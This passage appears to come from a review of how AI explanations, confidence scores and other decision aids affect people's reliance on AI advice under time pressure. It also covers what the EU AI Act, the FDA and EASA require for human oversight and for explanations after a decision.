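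Amarasinghe and colleagues also tested fake explanations, which listed either random facts or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the buyer's internet address. Analysts rated these poorly but performed about as well with them as with real explanations. Real explanations made analysts more confident but did not reduce their mistakes or the number of purchases they passed to senior colleagues.

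Both studies had only three analysts, who always saw the explanations last. Practice could have made the explanations seem quicker to use than they were, and boredom could have made them seem less useful. Even so, the more realistic study gives a company little reason to pay analysts for the extra time spent reading explanations.

The analysts suggested that explanations would be more useful if they rearranged the screen to put the most relevant details first. This could save people enough searching to make up for the time they spend reading the explanation, while a list added to an unchanged record only gives them more to read.

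Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested explanations with professional content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Structured explanations reduced decision time by 7.4%, which would save about 37 minutes over 1,000 posts for a moderator who normally spends 30 seconds on each. Moderators often ignored generic explanations, which did not change their speed.

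The result supports the cost-of-checking theory, because the benefit depended on the form of the explanation. But speed alone does not show that moderators made better decisions. If structured explanations also led them to accept more of the AI's mistakes, handling the resulting appeals could use up the time the platform saved.

### Costs beyond reading time

Reading time is the easiest burden to measure, but explanations can also interrupt people, take up screen space, require training, or contribute to people abandoning the tool. Researchers have measured these burdens unevenly.

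| Cost | What researchers have measured | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Seconds per decision, including with fraud analysts and moderators | The delay in a busy emergency department |
| Interruption | Clinicians' concerns about alerts | Time lost and errors caused by adding reasons |
| Screen space | Time spent looking at an AI interface | How much of that time is due to explanations |
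| Training | Ratings of how easy a tool is to learn | Hours needed to learn to judge its reasons |
| Abandonment | Falling use of SHAKED | Whether explanations slow the fall or speed it up |

An alert interrupts work whether or not anyone reads its explanation. When most alerts are unimportant, staff may begin to ignore them all, which clinicians call alert fatigue or alarm fatigue. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* lists alert fatigue and disruption to existing work among the barriers to using AI in emergency departments and intensive care. The clinicians interviewed by Rahman and colleagues warned that too many false alarms would destroy their trust in a tool.

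Even a fairly accurate alerting tool can produce mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are about to deteriorate, and a tool detects 80% of them but also flags 10% of the others. It will raise 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones. If staff take 20 seconds to read the explanation for each alert, they will spend 45 minutes reading, about 32 of them on false alarms.

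Reading an alarm's explanation could be worth the time if it showed that a sensor was loose and saved a nurse a walk to the bedside. If she has to examine the patient anyway, the explanation only adds to the interruption. Reducing false alarms would save both the reading and the walk, so it should usually come before improving the explanations.

Extra information on the screen also takes up attention. *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* reports that people examining dental X-rays looked at the surrounding interface for 5.5 seconds with AI and 2.3 seconds without it. They did not spend significantly less time on the X-ray, so the AI seems to have added to their work rather than distracted them from the image. The comparison covered the whole AI interface, so explanations may have accounted for little of the increase.

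Poor layout makes explanations take more effort to use. The HIV prototype labelled visits with numbers instead of dates, so clinicians could not easily tell when a patient's results had changed. One clinician also wanted to know how old a record of drug use was before relying on it. Designers could fix both problems by adding dates, which would help clinicians check the prediction more than a longer explanation of the model would.

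Usability ratings can hide how much training a system needs. After a short video, staff rated the HIV prototype 4.69 out of 5 for ease of learning, but they were less satisfied with its explanations. It is much easier for users to learn which button opens a list of factors than to learn when that list should make them suspicious. Haas and colleagues describe a heart-failure system that would require cardiologists to complete a tutorial, read a printed guide and assess their own understanding before using it. A hospital would have to repeat much of this training whenever staff changed.

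Experience with AI may not be enough to make up for a lack of training. In the student-prediction experiment, people with AI experience switched to wrong advice in 32.3% of cases, compared with 40.2% for people without it. But they also switched to right advice less often (47.1% compared with 51.0%), so some of their apparent skill at resisting wrong advice may have been general scepticism.

People may stop using an AI if its explanations slow them down, and this could outweigh all the other drawbacks of explanations. Suppose an AI without explanations improves a doctor's chance of a correct decision by four percentage points whenever she uses it, and she uses it for 60% of patients. It then adds 2.4 correct decisions per 100 patients. If explanations raise the improvement to five points but slow her down, so she uses the AI for only 45% of patients, it adds 2.25. A test that made every participant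 read the explanations would favour the version with explanations, even though it helped fewer patients.

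## Whether lighter aids can do the same work

Designers who want to save a doctor's time can show her something shorter than an explanation, such as a percentage or a note about the kinds of patients the AI tends to misjudge. They can also keep the explanation but show it less often, or make her think before she sees it. Reading a percentage takes perhaps a second, but giving an answer before seeing the AI's advice can take as long as the decision itself.

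### How a confidence score works

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Among all the patients for whom the AI reports 80% confidence, it should be right about 80% of the time. Engineers test this by sorting past cases into groups by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A common summary, the expected calibration error, is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

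**ECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |accuracy − average confidence|**

Suppose the AI reported 90% confidence for 60 patients and was correct for 85% of them, and reported 65% confidence for another 40 and was correct for 60%. Its confidence was five percentage points too high in both groups, so its calibration error is five points.

To be useful, a confidence score must be well calibrated and also higher when the AI's advice is right than when it is wrong. An AI that is right in 80% of cases and reports 80% for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but its score cannot help a doctor tell which patients it is wrong about.

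If it does vary, a doctor can use it without reading anything else. For a yes-or-no decision, and with no other information, she should follow the advice if:

**confidence > L / (1 + L)**

L is again the harm of accepting wrong advice divided by the harm of rejecting right advice. If sending home a patient with pneumonia does twice as much harm as an unnecessary admission, the doctor should follow advice to discharge only when the AI is more than 67% confident, but follow advice to admit whenever it is more than 33% confident. At 60% confidence, she should therefore admit the patient whichever the AI recommends.

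### What happens when the score is wrong

People respond strongly to an AI's stated confidence, whether or not it is warranted. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people had solved only about 26% of the puzzles without help.

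The AI's confidence label was appropriate on eight puzzles, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven, where the reverse was true, and showed medium confidence on five. Advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was appropriate but by only two when it was misleading.

When the AI's correct advice was labeled low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer rejected it far more often than they accepted it. When it was labeled high confidence, they accepted it more often than they rejected it. A high-confidence label on wrong advice also made people more likely to abandon a right answer. Participants rated the usefulness of high-confidence advice at 2.48 out of 4 and low-confidence advice at 1.87. The gap between advice with fitting labels (2.21) and advice with misleading ones (2.09) was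 much smaller.

The experiment shows how much damage a bad score can do, but it is weaker evidence for the benefit of a good one. On the eight favourable puzzles, the label effectively revealed whether the answer was right, which no real AI can do reliably. Everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order, so those eight may also have been easier to correct. Because everyone saw labels, the results cannot show whether people would have done better without them.

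### Why a score may not improve accuracy

In the vehicle task, Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence labels alongside the fuller display of the aid's reasoning. The 131 students had up to 25 seconds for each mission, and the aid was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% and 60%.

The students clearly used the labels. When the aid was less confident, they accepted less of its advice, both wrong and right, took longer and reported a higher workload. Yet their overall accuracy, speed and workload were no different from those of students who saw no labels. Extra caution on half the missions roughly cancelled out extra acceptance on the others.

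The fuller display improved students' accuracy overall, again by helping them accept right advice, but it did not help them make better use of the labels. When a low label warned them to look for a mistake, which is when the display should have helped most, they became warier but no better at finding the error.

The numbers on the labels may explain some of this. Even advice marked "somewhat confident" was more likely to be right than wrong, so a student with no other information would have done best to accept it. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots had to respond to ice on their aircraft. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% when it was low. Pilots who saw its confidence change from case to case showed less automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many rejected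 all low-confidence advice, which was usually the right choice but meant rejecting some correct advice.

A confidence score can therefore save a hurried doctor the most time when it is low enough to settle the decision. Before adding one, a hospital could count how often that would happen. If the AI's confidence in advice to discharge never falls below 70%, the score will never cross the 67% threshold, and it can help only by prompting the doctor to look more closely at some patients.

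### Telling people where the AI fails

Another short aid is a record of how often the AI has been right. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of this record on 272 US adults, who judged from a table of facts whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right on 80% of the 40 cases, and participants learned the correct answer after each one.

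To estimate the AI's accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the AI would go wrong. A decision tree sorts cases into groups using a series of simple questions. The display showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant group, such as 82.5%, beside its overall accuracy of 80%.

The AI was wrong on eight cases. The researchers chose four "confident errors", in which its confidence and its accuracy on similar people were both above 80%, and four "flagged errors", in which both were below 80%. The table's last two columns compare the odds of accepting each kind of error with the odds for people who saw only the AI's suggestion.

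| Information shown | Correct decisions | Odds of accepting confident errors | Odds of accepting flagged errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Suggestion only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Suggestion and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Suggestion and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Suggestion and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The overall figure made people follow the AI more but barely changed their accuracy. Its apparent effect on both kinds of error could be due to chance. Only the groups shown confidence scores or the AI's accuracy on similar people did significantly better than people with no AI. Their advantage over people who saw only the AI's suggestion was smaller, at 3.5 and 2.5 points, and Behzad and colleagues did not test this difference directly.

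Both aids helped people reject flagged errors but made them more likely to accept confident ones. The net benefit therefore depends on the share of an AI's errors that are confident, which the researchers set at half. If most of an AI's errors were confident, its users could do worse with a score than without one.

Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, apply these results to physicians and argue that showing people the AI's accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original figures do not support this. People who saw that information had almost twice the odds of accepting a confident error as people who saw only the suggestion. They did somewhat better than people who saw confidence scores, but the difference was not statistically significant.

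A figure for the AI's accuracy on similar patients might still suit an emergency department, because it takes only a glance to read. The main difficulty is finding enough similar patients. The income data covered almost 200,000 people, but a hospital might have only 20 similar past cases. If the AI was right in 16 of them, its true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

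### Explaining a model's limits in advance

Designers can also describe an AI's weaknesses during user training, which adds no time to each decision. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, where 418 people in the UK rated a skin-cancer model's predictions for 15 images. Every image came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap. Beforehand, some participants saw no example predictions, while others saw confident ones, doubtful ones or both. One group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

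It made no difference whether the examples were confident or doubtful. Compared with seeing no examples, learning about the model's limits affected people's ratings of individual predictions, but not consistently. When the researchers compared the ratings with six measures of the model's performance, the groups' calibration differed on three measures for trust and four for estimates of accuracy. After adjusting for how trusting people were to begin with, the researchers found no clear effect of the warning on scores from a general trust questionnaire.

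Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular predictions people saw mattered more than what they had learned beforehand, but the way they measured calibration makes this conclusion less secure. They used the gap between a person's trust and the model's performance on the images that person saw, so two people with identical trust would have different gaps if one happened to see more mistakes. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of images accounted for 6.4% of the variation, and the information given beforehand accounted for another 5.4%.

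Participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 images, which is unsurprising if nobody told them which predictions were wrong. The study also measured ratings rather than decisions, so it cannot show whether a doctor who knew that a model was unreliable on blurred images would reject its advice about one.

### Making people think before they accept

People can ignore confidence scores and warnings, but not cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each and chose a replacement with a similar flavour.

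A simulated AI suggested ingredient replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the others, it suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence score when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs worked differently:

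- **On demand:** participants had to click a button to see the suggestion and explanation.
- **Update:** they answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** they saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image.

The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace. It combines the three forcing designs because the researchers found no significant differences between them.

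| | Accepted the AI's wrong choice | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct over all meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing people to think cut overreliance by 16 points and more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people with no AI. Their accuracy over all meals hardly changed, so losses when the AI was right must have roughly offset the gain. Judging from the averages, accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing is therefore not a general improvement, though it could be worthwhile for a doctor who mainly fears missing a serious illness.

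The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues is best known for finding that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted the AI slightly less with these designs and were slightly less keen to use it often, but both differences could be due to chance. They found the task equally difficult either way.

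The rest of the evidence for this conflict is correlational. People who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, got fewer answers right when the AI was wrong. This might be because effective designs are unpleasant to use, but trusting people might also overrely on the AI whatever the design. The conflict is plausible, and it matters in practice because doctors can stop using a tool they dislike, but the experiment supports it less firmly than its reputation suggests.

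Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing would mainly help people who enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, only those people became significantly better at choosing both the ingredient and its replacement. But both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient. Accuracy rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy demanding thought and from 9% to 26% among the others.

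Answering first has had mixed results in other studies. It increased overreliance in the student-prediction experiment by Spillner and colleagues. But in the skin disease study, Columbia University reports that even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first, especially if it came with a language model's explanation. Answering first probably helps most when people can form a reasonable opinion of their own, since someone who is guessing has little reason to defend their first answer.

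It can also slow people down, adding 14 seconds to each alien puzzle under time pressure. A compulsory 30-second wait would add 50 minutes over 100 patients unless the doctor could use the time to examine them. Many doctors already form an opinion before they open an AI tool, and recording it might take one click. They might get most of the benefit for very little extra time.

### Six kinds of support for planning meals

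Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared explanations, confidence levels and more demanding designs in one experiment. Their 108 participants answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. They answered each one alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and finally with the suggestion and one of six kinds of support. With only the suggestion, people corrected 42% of their wrong answers when the AI was right and abandoned 46% of their right answers when it was wrong.

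Participants' accuracy improved when they saw the AI's confidence beside an estimate of their own. It did not improve when they were asked to estimate both figures themselves, or when they were given questions that the AI wrote to make them reflect. They also found those questions less easy and useful than written explanations, rating them 3.9 on average compared with 5.4, which fits the conflict that Buçinca and colleagues described.

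The other results are hard to rely on. According to the paper's summary, charts of past performance significantly improved accuracy, but in its results section the effect is borderline. In the text, the AI's questions reduced trust, but the table lists the same figures for the charts. Each design had only 18 participants. They always saw the support on their third attempt at a question, so extra thinking time could explain some of the gains.

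### Responding to a user's trust

An aid that slows everyone down wastes the time of people who already trust the AI about the right amount. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) propose changing the AI's behaviour as a user's trust changes. When trust is low, the AI would give reasons for its recommendation. When trust is too high, it would give reasons why the recommendation might be wrong, or pause before letting the user continue. In the paper, doctors with low trust rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise, so reassuring them could help a lot.

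The system would need an estimate of how much the doctor trusted it. Asking her before every decision would use up some of the time saved, but the system could estimate her trust from how she had responded to earlier advice. It would also have to determine whether her trust was too high or too low for this patient. Otherwise, its reasons could remove a useful doubt, as in the prescribing experiment. The adjustment should therefore depend on both her trust and the AI's likely accuracy in the case.

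Telling people to be suspicious is easier but seems ineffective. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments by its psychologists Peters and Scharlau. Participants classified images with advice that became less accurate during the experiment. Encouraging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. A general warning gives people a reason to reject advice without helping them choose which advice to reject.

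### Showing information only on request

Designers can leave the choice to users, as in the adaptable vehicle display. People opened it on 41% of missions but did not become more accurate. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on when to show advice. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with advice from an AI that was right in 92.5% of cases.

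In one experiment, 80 people either always saw the AI's verdict or had to request it. When they had to request it, they did so in about 27% of cases and were then more likely to follow it. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. When the AI was right, people did slightly worse if they had to ask, because they passed up advice that would have corrected them. When the AI was wrong, they did somewhat better if they had to ask, but this difference could be due to chance.

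In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict but could also request a percentage for how similar it had found the faces. They requested it in 20% of cases where the AI was wrong and 12% where it was right, so they had some sense of when to look. But those who requested it were less likely to follow the AI even when it was right. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask for advice when they are undecided, but for supporting information when they already doubt the advice. A doctor who opens an explanation because she disagrees with the AI may therefore be hard to convince.

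In the remaining experiment, the 86 participants had no choice. They first judged each pair on their own and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with them, which happened in about 15% of cases. They rejected a correct AI verdict in 4.0% of final answers, compared with 5.6% when they always saw the verdict. But they gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 2.8%, compared with 2.1%.

In 1.9 of those 2.8 cases, the person and the AI had independently made the same mistake, so no verdict appeared to prompt a second look. Total accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 92.3% for people who always saw the verdict, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing advice only after a disagreement therefore spared people from reading most of it without reducing their accuracy.

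### Showing explanations only for doubtful cases

A system could also use its confidence score to decide when to explain its advice. Suppose an AI is right about 80 patients in 100. Its confidence is high for 70 of them, including 7 it gets wrong, and lower for the other 30, including 13 it gets wrong. Suppose also that a doctor takes 30 seconds to read an explanation and catches half the errors in the cases where she reads one. The table shows what she gains from each policy.

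| Explanations shown | Reading time | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| For every patient | 50 minutes | 10 |
| Only when confidence is low | 15 minutes | 6.5 |

Explaining only the cases where the AI's confidence is low catches almost two thirds as many errors in less than a third of the time. That is attractive for a busy department, but it leaves the seven high-confidence errors without an explanation. The income experiment found that people become more willing to accept an error when the AI's confidence appears high, so these errors may also be the most dangerous. A doctor who learns that explanations appear only in doubtful cases may assume that advice without one is safe.

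Confident errors are especially likely when the AI's input gives no sign that something is wrong. If a loose sensor reports an oxygen saturation of 89%, the reading supports admission and gives the AI no basis for lowering its confidence. The AI might also mistake an illness that was absent from its training data for an ordinary case of something else. In the sensor case, the selection would hide an explanation that could have shown the doctor the suspicious reading.

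A second signal could catch some of these errors. The reliability score in the skin-cancer study by Ventura and colleagues measures how closely an image resembles those the model learned from. One image had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of 11. Showing an explanation when either the model's confidence or the reliability score was low would help with unusual patients, but not when the model was confidently wrong about an image similar to those it learned from.

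Designers can also choose which advice to explain based on how much harm an error would do. For example, the system could explain all advice to discharge a patient, but explain advice to admit only when its confidence is low. The most harmful errors would then come with an explanation even when the AI's confidence was high.

### The aids compared

The added times in the table are per case unless noted otherwise. The evidence ratings concern the effect on people's decisions, not on their trust.

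| Aid | Time cost | Effect on overreliance | Effect on underreliance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | A glance | Lower for doubtful errors, higher for confident ones | Lower for confident advice, higher for doubtful advice | Moderate for these shifts; mixed for accuracy |
| Overall accuracy figure | A glance, or learned once | No clear change | Lower | Weak: one experiment |
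| Accuracy on similar cases | A glance | Lower for flagged errors, higher for confident ones | Lower overall | Weak: one experiment |
| Limits explained in advance | Minutes, once | Unknown | Unknown | Very weak: trust ratings only |
| General warning to be sceptical | Seconds, once | No reliable benefit | Possibly higher | Weak: two experiments |
| Answering first | One click to many seconds | Often lower, but higher in one experiment | Unclear | Moderate, with conflicting results |
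| Compulsory wait | 30 seconds in the meal experiment | Lower | Probably higher | Weak: one experiment |
| Response to the user's trust | A pause or extra reading when trust is extreme | Meant to lower it | Meant to lower it | Weak: depends on judging trust correctly |
| Advice on request | Little, unless requested | Possibly lower | Higher | Moderate: one preregistered experiment |
| Advice only after disagreement | An answer every time, but little reading | Higher when person and AI share errors | Lower | Moderate: one preregistered experiment |
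| Explanation only when confidence is low | Less than a third of full reading time in the example | Leaves confident errors unexplained | Unknown | Weak: indirect evidence |

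## What regulators ask for, and explanations read after the decision

A hospital that wants to use any of these aids also has to satisfy regulators. EU, US and aviation regulators expect users to be able to question an AI's advice, but they differ over what should happen when users have no time to do so. Some rules also call for explanations after the event, such as for a patient who disputes a decision or for an accident investigator.

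### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. The original 2024 text classes systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, so lawmakers must have expected some users to be in a hurry.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's current text, requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system was in tests and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so developers may not have to put a heatmap or a list of factors beside every recommendation. They might meet much of the requirement with test results and warnings, as critics of explanations would prefer. But the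 instructions go to the hospital, and the article does not ensure that doctors read them.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, requires developers to enable the people who oversee a system in use, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The oversight measures must also suit the risks and the context of use.

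The article does not mention urgency, and its general wording could support opposite conclusions. A developer might argue that a crowded emergency department justifies a very short explanation. A regulator might reply that doctors without time to interpret the output are not overseeing the system effectively.

The article also requires two competent people to separately verify any match made by AI that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person accepted 30% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only 9%. But they look at the same faces and may see the same verdict from the AI, so the share they both accept is likely to be higher.

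Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in the law. The requirement is difficult in practice partly because no single organisation controls all the causes of the bias. For example, the developer designs the display, but the hospital decides how many patients each doctor sees.

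Awareness of automation bias may not help much. In the image experiments by Peters and Scharlau, encouraging people to be sceptical tended to make their decisions worse. It is also hard to tell if an organisation has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes two unsolved problems, defining effective oversight and deciding when overseers recognise automation bias. A hospital could at least test its doctors on past cases with known answers, give them only as much time as they have on a normal shift, and measure their overreliance and underreliance, but Article 14 does not specify what result would be good enough.

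These requirements do not apply yet because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new schedule as the amendment's most important practical change. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which included emergency triage in the 2024 text. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI embedded in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

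### What the US regulator says about urgent decisions

Under a 2016 US law, software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that professionals must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration interprets these criteria. The agency does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. It adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, since they cannot adequately consider other information.

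In its examples, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that uses a patient's history to recommend a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but it does intend to enforce them if the software does this for acute back pain after an injury. It similarly distinguishes between predicting a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events and predicting the risk over the next 24 hours. The 24-hour example suggests that the agency's idea of urgency may extend well beyond the resuscitation room.

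A list of possible tests and treatments for adults with pneumonia symptoms could qualify for the exemption. The AI that recommends admitting the 74-year-old man with suspected pneumonia could not qualify, because it analyses his chest X-ray and the first criterion excludes software that analyses medical images. If its developer intended it for urgent decisions, it would also fail the fourth criterion, however good its explanation was.

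Software that fails a criterion remains subject to the rules for medical devices, which can include review before sale, but it is not banned. The agency therefore keeps the power to check tools whose advice clinicians have no time to check themselves. This is close to the argument for tested performance, although regulating a tool as a device does not guarantee that anyone has tested its effect on patients.

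The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and replaced that revision with the current version on 29 January. The 2022 guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion, which covers whether software supports a clinician's judgement or replaces it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the 6 January revision moved the limit to the fourth criterion but kept the same overall approach. Urgency fits better under the fourth criterion because the problem with haste is that the clinician cannot check the advice. Covington also notes that the agency still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical, and the National Law Review warns that the term could cover many areas of health care.

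For software that does qualify, the agency recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it, including the results of clinical studies. Clinicians could read most of this before a shift. The agency also recommends that the software flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data for each patient. A warning that an oxygen reading looks unreliable could help a clinician spot a loose sensor faster than a list of influential factors would. To avoid overloading clinicians, it recommends showing the information most relevant to the decision first, with further detail available.

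The weakness of this approach is that it depends on what the developer intends. A tool meant for routine appointments can qualify even if doctors end up using it when the waiting room is full. Even with enough time, clinicians may miss bad advice, as the sepsis simulation by Festor and colleagues showed.

### How much to tell a flight crew, and when

Aviation has the most specific guidance on timing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers it in a concept paper on machine learning, which AIN (2024) reported on in March. The paper is not binding, but it indicates what the agency is likely to expect when developers apply for approval.

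The need for explanations depends on what the AI does. A traffic display that uses AI to detect other aircraft better only has to meet the existing rules for cockpit design. An assistant that recommends where to divert a flight also needs to explain its recommendation, because the pilot has to decide whether to follow it. The agency considers an explanation relevant only if the reader can use it to judge whether the advice or action is appropriate. Fok and Weld similarly argue that explanations help when they let people verify an answer.

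The guidance also asks developers to weigh the benefit of detail against the effort of absorbing it. Explanations should be concise when time is short and can be fuller when the crew's workload is low. Crews should be able to request more detail, and developers should take urgency into account when timing explanations. The table summarises the agency's suggestions on timing.

| When | What the crew should learn |
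|---|---|
| Before the flight | How the system works, through training, and how the airline has customised it |
| Before the system acts | Anything that will affect the flight, such as its intention to lower the landing gear |
| While it acts | Strategic decisions with long-term effects |
| Afterwards | Reasons that the crew had no time for, or that they ask for later |

EASA calls knowledge from training "latent explainability", because crews can use it later to work out why the system did something. A doctor who had learned that a model misjudges blurred images might recognise the problem without reading anything. The idea is appealing for users with little time, but there is little evidence for it so far, and the warning that Ventura and colleagues tested had no consistent effect.

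The guidance is not entirely consistent about urgent situations. It recommends concise explanations when time is short, but states that crews neither need nor benefit from a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation. One way to reconcile the two is to explain early. For example, an assistant could show how it ranks nearby airports during a calm part of the flight, then display only its choice if an engine fails.

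The experiments partly support the more restrictive statement. Army pilots understood the situation better when their displays did not show the automation's reasoning. However, the timed vehicle task suggests that a display people can check at a glance may still help in an emergency.

EASA also expects users who trust a system to accept less detail, while users with low trust may want more before they accept its decisions. Adjusting detail to trust saves time if that trust matches the system's reliability. It needs more caution, though, because a pilot who trusts a poor system too much will get the least of the information that could correct her.

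EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes its plan for a second proposal to connect them to existing aviation rules. In September 2026, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. In another 2026 paper, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

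### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Some explanations are for people who took no part in the decision. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's current text, gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses an AI system to make a decision about them. The right covers most kinds of system listed in Annex III. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

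Suppose a triage system rates a man's case as not urgent, a nurse agrees, and his condition worsens while he waits. He could ask what the system recommended, whether the nurse followed it, and which facts mattered most. If the hospital answers that his oxygen level was normal, he might point out that a paramedic was giving him oxygen at the time of the reading. The hospital's answer would be useful to him even if it revealed nothing about how the model combined its inputs.

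After the decision, the person reading the explanation is the one who suffered from the error, so they have a strong reason to check the explanation and usually have the time. An explanation that takes 20 minutes to read would be useless at triage but reasonable in a complaint.

The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, is more sceptical, arguing that the new right may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and EU data protection law already contains an equivalent right.

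It is also unclear when people will be able to use this right. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the original start date of 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed the sections of the Act that contain Articles 13 and 14, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed part. Organisations may therefore argue that the right has no effect until December 2027.

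Explanations can also mislead patients, as a language model's explanations misled lay people in the skin disease study. If a hospital asked a language model to justify a triage decision, it might get a fluent defence of a mistake, and the patient might drop a valid complaint after reading it. It would be safer for the hospital to answer the patient from a record of what the system recommended and what the staff did.

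The same caution applies when a doctor discusses a decision with a patient. If she admits the man with suspected pneumonia because his oxygen is low, she can tell him so without mentioning the AI. If she followed the AI without a reason of her own, a list of factors produced afterwards would misrepresent how she decided.

### What to keep for a later review

A later review depends on what the system recorded when the decision was made. Developers update their models, so an explanation generated months later may describe a different version from the one the doctor used. The European Commission's text of Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where relevant, how organisations can collect, store and interpret a system's logs.

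EASA goes further and asks developers to record enough data to explain after a flight how the system behaved and interacted with users. Airlines would use the data to monitor safety, and developers would use it to see whether the system was operating in conditions it was not designed for. Accident investigators would need to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and find out whether communication between the crew and the system had deteriorated.

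A hospital could follow this model by storing the patient's data as the AI received them, the recommendation, any explanation shown, and the doctor's decision. It could also record whether the doctor opened the explanation. That would help designers find out whether doctors read the explanations, but it would not show whether they understood them.

These records can also be unfair to the doctor. A reviewer who has half an hour and knows the outcome may find a warning obvious, even though the doctor had four seconds to notice it. EASA points out that official accident investigations aim to prevent further accidents, not to establish individual responsibility, but a patient's claim may have to establish that responsibility. If hospitals use the same review for both purposes, staff may be less willing to admit that they accepted advice without checking it.

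### Whether later review improves later decisions

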